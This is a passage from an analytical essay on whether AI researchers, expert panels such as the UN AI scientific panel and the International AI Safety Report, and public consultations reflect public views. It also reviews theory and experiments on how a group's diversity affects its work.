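Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public by how they perceived AI's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 40.9 per cent of the scientists were "ambivalent", seeing both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21.2 per cent of the public. Scientists were also more likely to be positive (20.6 per cent, compared with 4.4 per cent of the public) and less likely to be sceptical (9.5 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent). Most of the others had ambiguous views.

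If sceptics are people who see high risks and few benefits, as the label suggests, then 50.4 per cent of the scientists and 46.5 per cent of the public saw high risks, while 61.5 per cent of the scientists and 25.6 per cent of the public saw high benefits. This fits the UCL and Pew results well. However, the study had a response rate of about 8 per cent, so it shares the UCL survey's main weakness.

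### An earlier comparison of values

Before ChatGPT's release, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) asked what people want from AI systems. It surveyed 743 American adults matched to the census, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay, such as labelling data for AI) and 175 people who worked on AI. After respondents who had failed more than one attention check were removed, 516, 607 and 140 remained, respectively.

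Each person chose the five most important of twelve values. In the general sample, 76 per cent chose safety, defined as a system working reliably and avoiding physical or psychological harm. More than 60 per cent also chose performance, privacy and accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

When respondents rated single values in imagined cases, such as a bank that uses AI to screen loan applicants, practitioners rated most values, including fairness, lower than comparable members of the public did. This is compatible with the earlier result, because someone can care more about fairness than about other values and still care less about all of them than another person does. The same difference between ranking and strength of feeling separates the UCL and Pew results.

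Of the practitioners, 52 per cent leaned liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the general sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this political difference accounts for about 27 per cent of the gap between the two groups' views of fairness. The smaller shares of women and Black people among practitioners account for about 15 per cent of the practitioners' lower ratings overall. Much of the difference therefore has some other cause, perhaps the work itself or the kind of people it attracts.

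The practitioner sample is weak. Of the 175 practitioners, 156 had answered an open call on Twitter and 19 came from mailing lists at one large technology company. Only 2.2 per cent of the 140 in the analysis were Black, or about three people, which is too few to show what Black practitioners think.

### Safety specialists and company staff

These surveys mostly cover AI researchers in general, so their results can't be assumed to hold for people who specialise in safety or governance. Safety makes up only a few per cent of AI research articles, so a broad sample of authors will include few specialists, and none of these studies reports their answers separately. Pew had too few respondents from non-profits and government, where many governance specialists work, to analyse them as groups. AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, but without a matching survey of the public. None of the comparisons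 here therefore compares a sound sample of safety and governance specialists with the public, although these specialists are the people most likely to advise governments about AI's dangers.

AI safety specialists may be closer to the public than other AI researchers are on at least one subject, the importance of making AI safe. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) compared how 524 machine learning researchers and 2,000 American adults rated the importance of various problems. The researchers attached less importance than the public to making AI systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. More recently, Eileen Yam of Pew told Wiblin in an interview that public anxiety comes partly from a sense that AI is fundamentally uncontrollable. Safety specialists also worry about control, but members of the public might be thinking of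 employers or the speed of change rather than a system that escapes its makers.

Company staff are a separate population. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's employees and American adults many of the same questions in August 2026. They found that 91 per cent of responding staff and 39 per cent of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-worthy discovery by 2030. Over half of the responding staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of American workers.

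The two samples differ in ways that affect these figures, as Park (2026) details in the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*. The 10,980 adults came from an opt-in online panel, weighted to match the population, while the 1,334 staff answered an unweighted internal poll. Between 12 and 21 per cent of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, whereas staff could skip a question but could not give that answer. The analysis excluded the "don't know" answers, and including them would lower the public's 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. Even a sound comparison would soon go out of date, because the 39 per cent had risen to 44 when the pollsters repeated the public survey in September.

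The result fits poorly with an idea that O'Donovan and colleagues draw from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology tend to be more uncertain about it than those slightly further away. Anthropic's staff are among the people closest to AI, yet nine in ten gave the same answer. They use the newest models every day, which may make them better informed. They may also have joined the company because they already expected rapid progress, and they have a stake in its success.

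None of these questions covered what staff want to happen. Among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in the two groups. Sacher and colleagues therefore attribute the disagreement to different beliefs about what AI will be able to do, rather than different theories about the labour market. When the team fed the answers into an economic model, the median staff member's implied American growth of 17.1 per cent in 2030, compared with 5.4 per cent for the public. The staff figure is above the 15 per cent a year in Anthropic's most extreme published scenario. That scenario, labelled "extreme" in *What will our economic future look like?*, also has falling wages for office and other knowledge workers.

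### Other countries and affected groups

All of these comparisons use the public in Britain or the United States, so it is unclear whether researchers are more optimistic than people elsewhere. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Kapania and colleagues in which Indian adults were optimistic about AI, in contrast to Western scepticism. The UCL sample included 714 researchers in low- and middle-income countries, 60 per cent of them in China and India, but the team had no survey of the public in those countries for comparison.

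The widest international evidence comes from people who already use AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* used an AI interviewer to question users of the company's Claude models in 159 countries and 70 languages. The same person often expressed both hope and alarm. A lawyer in Israel used AI to review contracts but feared they were losing the ability to read without it. An American technical support worker had lost a job to an AI system. The survey leaves out people who can't afford AI or refuse to use it, and it has no matching sample of researchers.

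Where researchers grew up also seems to affect their views. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was to manage the risks of competition between the United States and China over AI, on a scale from 0 to 3. Researchers with a first degree from a European university gave it an average of 1.59, those from American universities 1.90 and those from Chinese universities 2.26. The American public's average was 2.52, closest to that of the researchers from Chinese universities.

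The survey by Jakesch and colleagues provides some evidence on groups that AI may affect more than others. Women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than other respondents did. People who had experienced discrimination did not rate fairness more highly than other respondents did, but they were more likely to put it ahead of privacy. Crowdworkers, whose labour goes into many AI systems, had much the same priorities as the general public.

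Moreira and colleagues tested whether prominent people from under-represented groups share the views of those groups. They compared 330 Americans, representative in age, sex, ethnicity and politics, with the 100 people on *Time* magazine's 2023 list of the most influential figures in AI. Women and people of colour on the list often had different views from women and people of colour in the public sample. Academics, younger people and non-billionaires on the list had views closer to the public's. This suggests that a female adviser may not speak for women in general, but the evidence is weak. The researchers took the influential people's views from magazine interviews about their careers and achievements, while the public recorded their hopes and fears on a website built for the study, so some of the differences could come from what the journalists chose to ask.

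### Shared worries and shared interests

Sharing people's worries is only a first step towards representing them substantively. A researcher and a patient may be equally afraid that a hospital will misuse medical records, but if the researcher expects the hospital's AI system to save many lives and the patient expects little from it, they may want opposite decisions about whether to install it. The gap in expected benefits could therefore lead to different advice even where people agree about the harms. Expecting larger benefits need not make researchers reckless. In a survey of 475 members of a large AI association, which O'Donovan and colleagues also cite, 77 per cent put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

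In surveys from 2018 and 2019 compared by Zhang and colleagues, AI researchers and the American public both put data privacy, mass surveillance and the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important problems, but they trusted different institutions to handle AI in the public interest. On a scale from 0 to 3, researchers rated their trust in the United Nations at 1.74, compared with 1.06 for the American public. Researchers working in the United States rated their trust in the American military at 0.73, compared with 1.56 for the public. A researcher who shared the public's concern about surveillance could therefore easily have proposed an international body that much of the public did not trust. The wording of the questions differed slightly between the surveys, and trust in particular institutions may have changed since.

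Researchers can disagree with the public and still represent it well. In Pew's surveys, 62 per cent of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public. If the experts are right, an expert who pressed for retraining schemes would serve drivers better than one who repeated what most people believe. But the experts could be wrong, and drivers might prefer limits on self-driving trucks to retraining, so someone would still have to ask the drivers.

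Survey answers are also weak evidence of what researchers do. Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects, and in the survey by Zhang and colleagues 31 per cent said they would resign, or threaten to, if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither team could check whether respondents would act on these answers when their own jobs were at risk. Most of the UCL respondents also thought the technology industry has too much influence over research priorities, so researchers who share the public's worries may have little freedom to work on them.

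## Who sits on official bodies, staffs AI governance and answers consultations

Surveys describe what AI researchers think in general, but governments take advice from particular people, some of whom sit on official bodies that publish their membership. Anyone can check these membership lists, and unlike surveys, they don't depend on who responds.

### How the UN chose its scientific panel

The UN designed its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to be representative. Once a year, the panel's 40 members summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI, without prescribing policies.

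The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, set the rules in its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025). Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Selectors had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one.

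An open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, or about 65 for every seat, according to the UN's *FAQ*. *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. António Guterres then sent 40 names to the General Assembly. Lennon reports in *AI 'moving at the speed of light' warns Guterres* that his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, told journalists the 40 were chosen for their globally recognised expertise in AI, and that geography and gender had also counted.

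Tony Oweke previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that the bloc wanted governments to be more involved in nominating experts for the panel, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Under the resolution, governments' nominations receive "due consideration", which leaves the Secretary-General free to follow them or not.

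When the list reached the General Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from a UN information office, reports 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. She also said that Washington was concerned about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen it, Newsday reported. The charge of overreach is hard to square with the panel's lack of power to set or enforce rules, though a government might reasonably fear that a UN assessment will lead to UN rules later. The complaint about transparency is stronger, because the FAQ lists the criteria, dates and number of applications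 but doesn't explain how the reviewers got from 2,600 candidates to 40, or how much a government's backing helped.

Despite American objections, the panel has two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, both computer scientists at state universities. Because members serve in a personal capacity, neither represents the American government in Pitkin's formalistic sense. The government did not appoint them, and the resolution contains no procedure for removing them.

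### Balanced by region, unlike the world

The UN's *Panel Members* gives each member's country and a short biography. The table groups the 40 members by nationality, using the UN's *Regional groups of Member States*, with Türkiye and the United States in the Western group, as the UN does for elections. It also groups members by main job, which takes some judgement. For example, Andrei Neznamov of Russia has posts at a research institute and at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and the table lists him under companies.

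| Regional group | Members | University or research institute | Company | Other | Seats in proportion to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 22.9 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Western Europe and others | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 4.6 |

The last column shows how many seats each regional group would have if seats were allocated by population. The Asia-Pacific group has about 4.76 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people, so it would have 22.9 of the 40 seats (4.76 ÷ 8.3 × 40), but it has 10. The Western group, with about 960 million people, would have 4.6 seats but has 15. The Western group has one panel member for every 64 million people, compared with one for every 476 million in the Asia-Pacific group. About 13 of the 40 seats would have to move to a different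 region for the panel to match the world's population.

Population is a demanding standard that few governments would accept. India and China have more than a third of the world's people, so they would get about 14 seats between them, but the limit of two members per nationality allows them at most four. Allocating seats by number of countries would give the Asia-Pacific and African groups about 11 each, Latin America and the Caribbean 7, the Western group 6 and Eastern Europe 5. By that measure, the Asia-Pacific group's 10 seats are close to its share and the African group has three too few. The Western group has far more than its share by either measure.

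The panel's makeup doesn't match research output either. China contributes to 25 per cent of AI research articles and the United States to 14 per cent, by ETO's count, but each has 5 per cent of the seats. The limit on seats per nationality keeps the two countries from dominating, and most of the freed seats go to people from other countries, 35 in all.

Nationality can also mislead, because many members work abroad. Four of the eight African members are professors at universities in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States. The members from Iran, Latvia, and Saint Kitts and Nevis teach at American universities. Counting these seven by workplace would give the Western group 22 of the 40 seats. Some keep close ties with home. Tegawendé Bissyandé, a professor in Luxembourg, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a government that wants the panel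 to draw on experience of running AI systems with poor connections and few engineers might prefer members who work under those conditions, such as Joyce Nakatumba Nabende, who heads an AI centre at Makerere University in Uganda.

The gender balance is much closer, at 19 women and 21 men. A random draw of 40 from the American AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data would include about 11 women. The selectors evidently looked for women, and they had 2,600 applications to choose from.

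Most members of the UN scientific panel are computer scientists. The exceptions include a philosopher, an expert on children's rights online, a physician, an economist, two physicists and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the panel with Yoshua Bengio. No member's biography mentions a trade union, although American adults worry about jobs much more than AI experts do. However, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists economic implications among the seven areas the panel covered in July.

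### Members' other interests

Seven of the 40 members work for companies. Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology firms; judging by the members' biographies, these are Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. He doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, as governments widely agreed it should. Other members also have ties to the industry. Jian Wang, who runs a Chinese research laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud business, and Vukosi Marivate, a professor in Pretoria, co-founded the company Lelapa AI. But a panel without people who have such ties would know less about how companies build and sell AI.

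The UN's main safeguard is disclosure. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep doing so. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these declarations, so outsiders may have no way to check them. It does call for public disclosure of the voluntary contributions it invites from states, companies and foundations to support the panel's work.

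Two disputes show how hard it is to settle such questions from a list of names. Ukraine abstained because it considered Neznamov's links with Russian institutions a potential conflict of interest. The General Assembly voted on the 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose just one of them. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, September 2026) alleges that the panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A donor's support is much less visible in a short biography than a job at Meta.

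### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report separates its writers from government representatives. World leaders asked for it at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio chaired the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which came out in February 2026. Like the UN panel, it makes no policy recommendations.

Thirty-three people wrote it under Bengio. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A fuller draft then went to 24 senior advisers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an advisory panel of government nominees. The writers considered the comments and used those they thought appropriate, so none of these groups had a veto.

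Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one member of the advisory panel, according to Bengio's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The nominees listed on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page as of July 2025 included Canada's chief science adviser and a computer science professor from São Paulo. According to the same page, nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. The United States is not on the latest list of nominating countries.

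Of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the report, 16 are outside the UN's Western group, but few of the senior advisers and writers work outside it. Four of the 24 senior advisers do, two in China, one in Brazil and one in Chile. Among the 33 writers, only Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, has an employer that is clearly outside the group. Two others are independent. These figures count where people work, and some of the writers may have grown up elsewhere. Nine of the writers work at American universities, although the US government sent no adviser.

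Fourteen of the writers work at universities, four at research institutes and one at a British government funding agency. Another 12 work at think tanks and specialist organisations such as Epoch AI, Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which belong to the small field that McAleese counted. None lists an AI company as an employer. The writers include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who has studied the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, so the team isn't closed to people who criticise narrow definitions of safety.

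The reviewers comprise 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies, among them Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The civil society label is loose, since it covers NASSCOM, the trade association of India's software industry. The civil society list also includes five organisations that each employ one of the writers, among them SaferAI and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. This needn't compromise the review, because colleagues can be harsh critics, but at most 25 of the 30 civil society organisations are independent of the writers' employers.

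The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks" from the most capable general-purpose systems and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. Bengio and colleagues refer readers to the UN panel, among others, for these broader concerns. Much of what the AI ethics community studies has therefore moved from a report with a mainly Western writing team to a panel with wider membership.

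The two bodies overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two of the report's senior advisers, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany, sit on the UN panel, as does Balaraman Ravindran of India, one of the report's listed authors. Australia has a different representative on each body, but both are research directors at CSIRO, the national science agency. Qinghua Lu is on the UN panel, and the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* names Liming Zhu as the country's adviser to the report. Governments that consult both documents will therefore get two assessments that aren't fully independent.

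### The staff behind the reports

Advisers usually have other jobs, so the permanent staff who organise their work can matter a good deal. The International AI Safety Report's secretariat had 14 named members, nine from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Quebec research institute founded by Bengio, the report's chair. One government and the chair's institute therefore provided all the support for a report with nominees from 29 countries. The writers had full discretion over the content, and there's no sign that the secretariat interfered, but the arrangement depends on a few people and on Britain's willingness to pay.

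Gill and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinate the UN panel's secretariat, which also has staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The same three bodies reviewed the candidates. Oweke writes that member states did not want to entrust this work to Gill's office and preferred to draw more widely on the expertise of UN agencies. They were cautious partly because UN agencies compete for donors' money and for responsibility over AI, and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their own positions.

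According to the UN, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and nobody at the UN has to approve the findings. The short timetable is more likely to give the secretariat influence, because members may have to rely on whatever material its staff can give them. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released its preliminary report four months later, on 1 July. The UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over a cycle of reports, and its counterpart on biodiversity takes three.

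The founding resolution has no rules on how the panel should write its reports or settle disagreements. Britain urged the new members to agree on such procedures and publish them. On the climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of member states decides the rules, which gives governments more control but also slows the work. Governments have found it increasingly hard to agree on the climate reports.

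### Who answers public consultations

People don't have to be selected to answer a public consultation, so in principle consultations should reach those whom expert bodies leave out. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They chose these countries partly because their governments publish the comments they receive, while some others, such as Canada's, do not. If governments that publish comments are also more willing to listen to them, the results may make governments in general look more responsive than they are.

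They listed all the respondents and sorted them by how they described themselves. The table's percentages are shares of published comments, and its rates per million people use rounded population figures.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | National AI roadmap |
| Open for comment | 1 June – 4 August 2023 | 20 February – 27 March 2024 | 29 January – 6 February 2024 |
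| Comments | 510 (447 published) | 326 | 73 |
| Comments per million people | about 19 | about 1 | about 1.4 |
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies and trade associations | 30% | 12% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Public bodies | 1% | 0% | 11% |

In each country, far fewer than one person in a thousand took part. The main problem, however, is that people who answer a consultation choose themselves, so even half a million comments could give a distorted picture of public opinion, whereas a random sample of 510 Australians would be a decent guide to Australian opinion. Unlike a poll, a consultation can still bring in an argument or a piece of information that officials had missed, and one good submission may be enough for that.

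Companies and trade associations sent about as many of the published comments as universities, think tanks and non-profits did. The counts were 136 and 131 in Australia, and 39 and 42 in the United States. These counts are a poor measure of influence, because a two-line comment counts the same as a long legal submission and a large company can also ask for a meeting.

The Colombian ministry's form was for individuals, and Aaronson and Moreno then sorted all 73 respondents by sector, so the 1 per cent for "individuals" doesn't mean that organisations wrote the rest. Nearly 80 per cent of the respondents claimed expertise in education, research and innovation. Of the three governments, only Colombia's asked about sex, ethnicity and disability. There is no comparable information on whether respondents in Australia and the United States resembled the population, and many individuals gave no name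 (47 of 161 in Australia and 81 of 241 in the United States).

Aaronson and Moreno conclude that the American respondents were insiders rather than the broad public, largely because officials advertised the consultation through speeches at Washington think tanks and a notice in the government's official journal. It's a plausible guess, but the number of insiders is unknown, because three quarters of the comments came from individuals and a third of those were anonymous. Some respondents described themselves only as "artist" or "systems engineer". The subject was also narrower than in the other countries' consultations, which probably attracted people with strong views on open models. Anonymous respondents tended to favour openness.

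The governments' methods partly explain the differences in turnout. American officials asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia allowed nine days for comments. Its ministry released the draft roadmap two days before the consultation opened but did not include it in the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry posted about the consultation on social media five days before the deadline.

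Australia allowed nine weeks for comments and also held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 round tables with another 204. More people may therefore have taken part in the events than sent comments, although the government released no details about the participants. The Robodebt scandal may have encouraged some people to respond, as Aaronson and Moreno suggest. While the consultation was open, a royal commission published its findings on the scheme, in which the government had used automated calculations to demand welfare repayments unlawfully, often from vulnerable people.

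### What governments did with the comments

The American agency published its report in July 2024. The report mentioned that the agency had asked for comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions. Alan Davidson, the official in charge, had already said in a speech on 21 March, six days before the consultation closed, that the agency had "listened to concerns".

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the deadline. According to the document, citizens' comments improved it, and the ministry later told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and included relevant ones. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes from the consultation. The ministry had consulted academics and industry leaders before it asked the public, and by then the main choices may have been hard to change.

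Australia took five months to publish an interim response, which paired respondents' concerns with planned measures. The government replied to points from specific submissions, including those from the software company Salesforce, an insurance association and an anonymous individual. After respondents called for specialised oversight, it also set up a temporary expert group to help design safeguards. The group worked until the end of September 2024.

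Aaronson and Moreno compared the three governments using a scale adapted from an association of public participation specialists. The scale runs from informing people, through consulting and involving them, to letting them decide. They added two intermediate steps, acknowledging comments and responding to them, and placed all three governments at "acknowledge". They argue that the comments didn't really change any of the governments' policies.

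That seems harsh on Australia, whose expert group may be such a change, although published documents can't settle whether it would have been formed anyway. Comments in the United States could also have changed officials' minds without the report showing it. The documents do show that Australian respondents could find out what the government had made of the comments, while American and Colombian respondents mostly could not. In OECD figures that Aaronson and Moreno cite, only 32 per cent of people across member countries thought it likely that their government would adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

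## Theory and experiments on whether a group's make-up changes its work

Surveys and membership lists show who works on AI's harms, but not whether other people would have done different work. Answering that requires a theory of how background affects thinking, or an experiment that gives different people the same task.

### Noticing a problem and having a say in it

According to standpoint theory, developed by feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding, people's position in society affects what they notice and come to know. For example, if an automated system stops someone's welfare payments, that person soon learns how long an appeal takes and which documents the online form won't accept, while the engineer who built the system may never have a reason to find out.

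In most versions of standpoint theory, people gain insight by reflecting on their experience, often with others who share it, rather than automatically from having it. A woman who has never thought about bias in hiring software may therefore notice no more of it than a man does. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test. If a mixed team does no better than a uniform one, a defender can always reply that its members had not reflected on their experience. Critics also point out that experiences differ within any large group, and that who makes a claim doesn't affect whether it is true. Standpoint theorists can accept the second point, since their main concern is which questions people think to ask.

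The democratic argument is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, even if experts would decide just as well without them, so no experiment on the quality of decisions could refute it. It applies most clearly to binding decisions, such as a law on automated welfare checks. A doctoral student's choice of thesis topic binds nobody, although a foundation that funds half a field comes closer to doing so. The argument supports giving people a say in decisions, which can be done without hiring them.

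These arguments also call for different kinds of diversity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* distinguishes egalitarian diversity (an even spread across many kinds of people), representative diversity (a match with some population) and normic diversity (the presence of people who differ from whoever counts as the norm). Ten men from ten disciplines, all living in California, would have egalitarian diversity of discipline but hardly any representative or normic diversity of gender or country. The best-known formal argument for diversity is about egalitarian diversity in ways of thinking.

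### Hong and Page's result

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a randomly chosen team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. Page (2007), in *Making the Difference*, put the conditions in plain words:

- The problem is hard enough that nobody always finds the best solution alone.
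- Everyone in the pool has some relevant skill.
- For any solution short of the best, someone in the pool can improve on it.
- The pool is large, and the team has more than a handful of members.

Suppose a safety test has four possible designs, A, B, C and D, which catch one, two, three and four faults respectively. Ines, Jon and Kim each start from a given design and improve it as far as they can.

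| Starting design | Ines reaches | Jon reaches | Kim reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 fault) | D | B | A |
| B (2 faults) | B | B | C |
| C (3 faults) | D | D | C |
| D (4 faults) | D | D | D |
| Average faults caught | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.75 |

Ines and Jon are the best two individuals, but neither can improve on B. As a team they average 3.5 at most, no better than Ines alone. Kim is the weakest of the three, but with her help either of the others can reach D from any starting point. From B, for example, Kim moves to C, and Ines moves from C to D. The example was designed so that Ines and Jon both get stuck at B, but Hong and Page argued that in a large pool the top performers come to resemble each other without anyone arranging it.

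Their main evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). The simulation arranged 2,000 possible solutions in a ring and gave each a random value from 1 to 100. Each problem-solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12, which allows 1,320 different solvers. A solver tried its step lengths in turn and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. Teams of nine worked as a relay, with each member starting where the last one got stuck. In the repeat, random teams averaged 94.82 over 1,000 rings, and teams of the best individuals averaged 92.53. The random team won 97.6 per cent of the time, but by only about two points.

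### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Hong and Page also offered a theorem to explain the simulation, and Page compared its certainty to that of 1 + 1 = 2. *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), by the mathematician Abigail Thompson, gives a counterexample. When two solutions have equal value, a solver can move from one to the other without improving the result, and a team can get stuck even though it meets the theorem's conditions. The theorem holds if no two solutions have equal value, but Thompson argued that this version is trivial.

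She illustrated this with a die whose faces stand for six problem-solvers, with number 1 the best. A team formed from 50 throws has about a 99.9 per cent chance of including all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. A second team takes the best 50 solvers from 10,000 throws. It will almost certainly consist of 50 copies of number 1, who all get stuck in the same places. The first team wins only because the second is made up of identical solvers, a team no employer could hire.

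Thompson also objected that the random teams in the simulation might have succeeded because of randomness rather than diversity, since computer scientists have long known that random choices can improve a search. She tested this by building teams that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity. These teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn replies that Thompson's criticisms are incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, though he values her discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues responded more specifically, by replacing Hong and Page's measure of diversity. That measure compares solvers position by position, so it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different although both use the same steps. The new one measures how much of the range of step lengths a team covers. Teams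 built for maximum coverage clearly beat random ones, which suggests that variety does help and that Thompson had tested a poor measure of it. Her case against using the theorem as advice on hiring still holds.

### When skill carries over

Grim and colleagues had a different reason to doubt the popular reading of the result, that diversity beats expertise. When the values in a ring are random, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next. The "best" solvers are those whose step lengths happen to suit that ring, whereas people normally expect an expert to do well on new problems of the same kind.

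To model expertise, Grim and colleagues smoothed the ring so that neighbouring solutions had similar values. Some solvers then did well across many rings. Once the randomly set values were on average more than about four places apart, teams of the best individuals scored higher than random teams, though again by a small margin (0.760 to 0.756 at a spacing of six). Random teams did better again when solvers could use a wider range of step lengths, for example steps of up to 24 at a spacing of eight. *Diversity and Democracy*, by Holman, Berger and colleagues, extended the model to teams that mixed experts with others, which often did best on smoother problems. When members worked in turn, the best mix was mostly experts with one or two others. When everyone searched at once, it was closer to half and half.

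AI work probably includes problems of both sorts. Experience should help an engineer test another model for a known weakness, while a wider range of guesses may help in anticipating how people will misuse a product that nobody has yet sold. But the models can't show which tasks belong to which sort. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that models of this type give no reliable evidence of when. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) even reverses the theorem by changing its assumptions, producing a rival result called "ability trumps diversity". Tests on people have also had mixed results. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues confirmed the Hong-Page prediction when participants guessed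 the number of marbles in a jar, but not when the same participants worked on an abstract statistical problem.

The simulated solvers have no gender, nationality or class. Page distinguished diversity of thinking from diversity of identity, and argued that the two often go together because training and life experience shape how people approach problems. Only evidence about real engineers can show how strongly they go together in AI work.

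### An experiment with AI engineers

In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from biographical details of the kind found on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, where the task counted as graded homework, and 60 were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew. The researchers also altered only the gender on some applications to see whether the predictions changed.

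The engineers were randomly assigned to four groups. "Skewed" here means that the people in the data were not a representative sample of the population.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline |
| Representative | None | Less bias |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate, mainly because predictions were less erratic, not less biased |
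| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed data | Less bias among those who understood the guide, but most did not follow it, and the group did worse than with the reminder alone |

Skewed data caused most of the bias. About a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to financial incentives.

The engineers' own traits mattered much less. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or people with low scores on a test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. This comparison is weaker than the one between data sets, because researchers cannot assign gender at random and the women on the course may have differed from the men in other ways. Only about 5 per cent of the engineers (some 20 people) were Black or Latino, so the trial could easily have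 missed a difference between them and the rest. The engineers also had little opportunity to use a different standpoint, because the researchers had already chosen what to predict, from which data and for what purpose. An engineer who thought that employers should not screen applicants this way could not act on that view.

Diversity did help in one respect. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, while a man's and a woman's errors were less alike, so averaging predictions across genders made them more accurate. A formula that Page calls the diversity prediction theorem explains why:

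error of the average = average individual error − spread of the predictions

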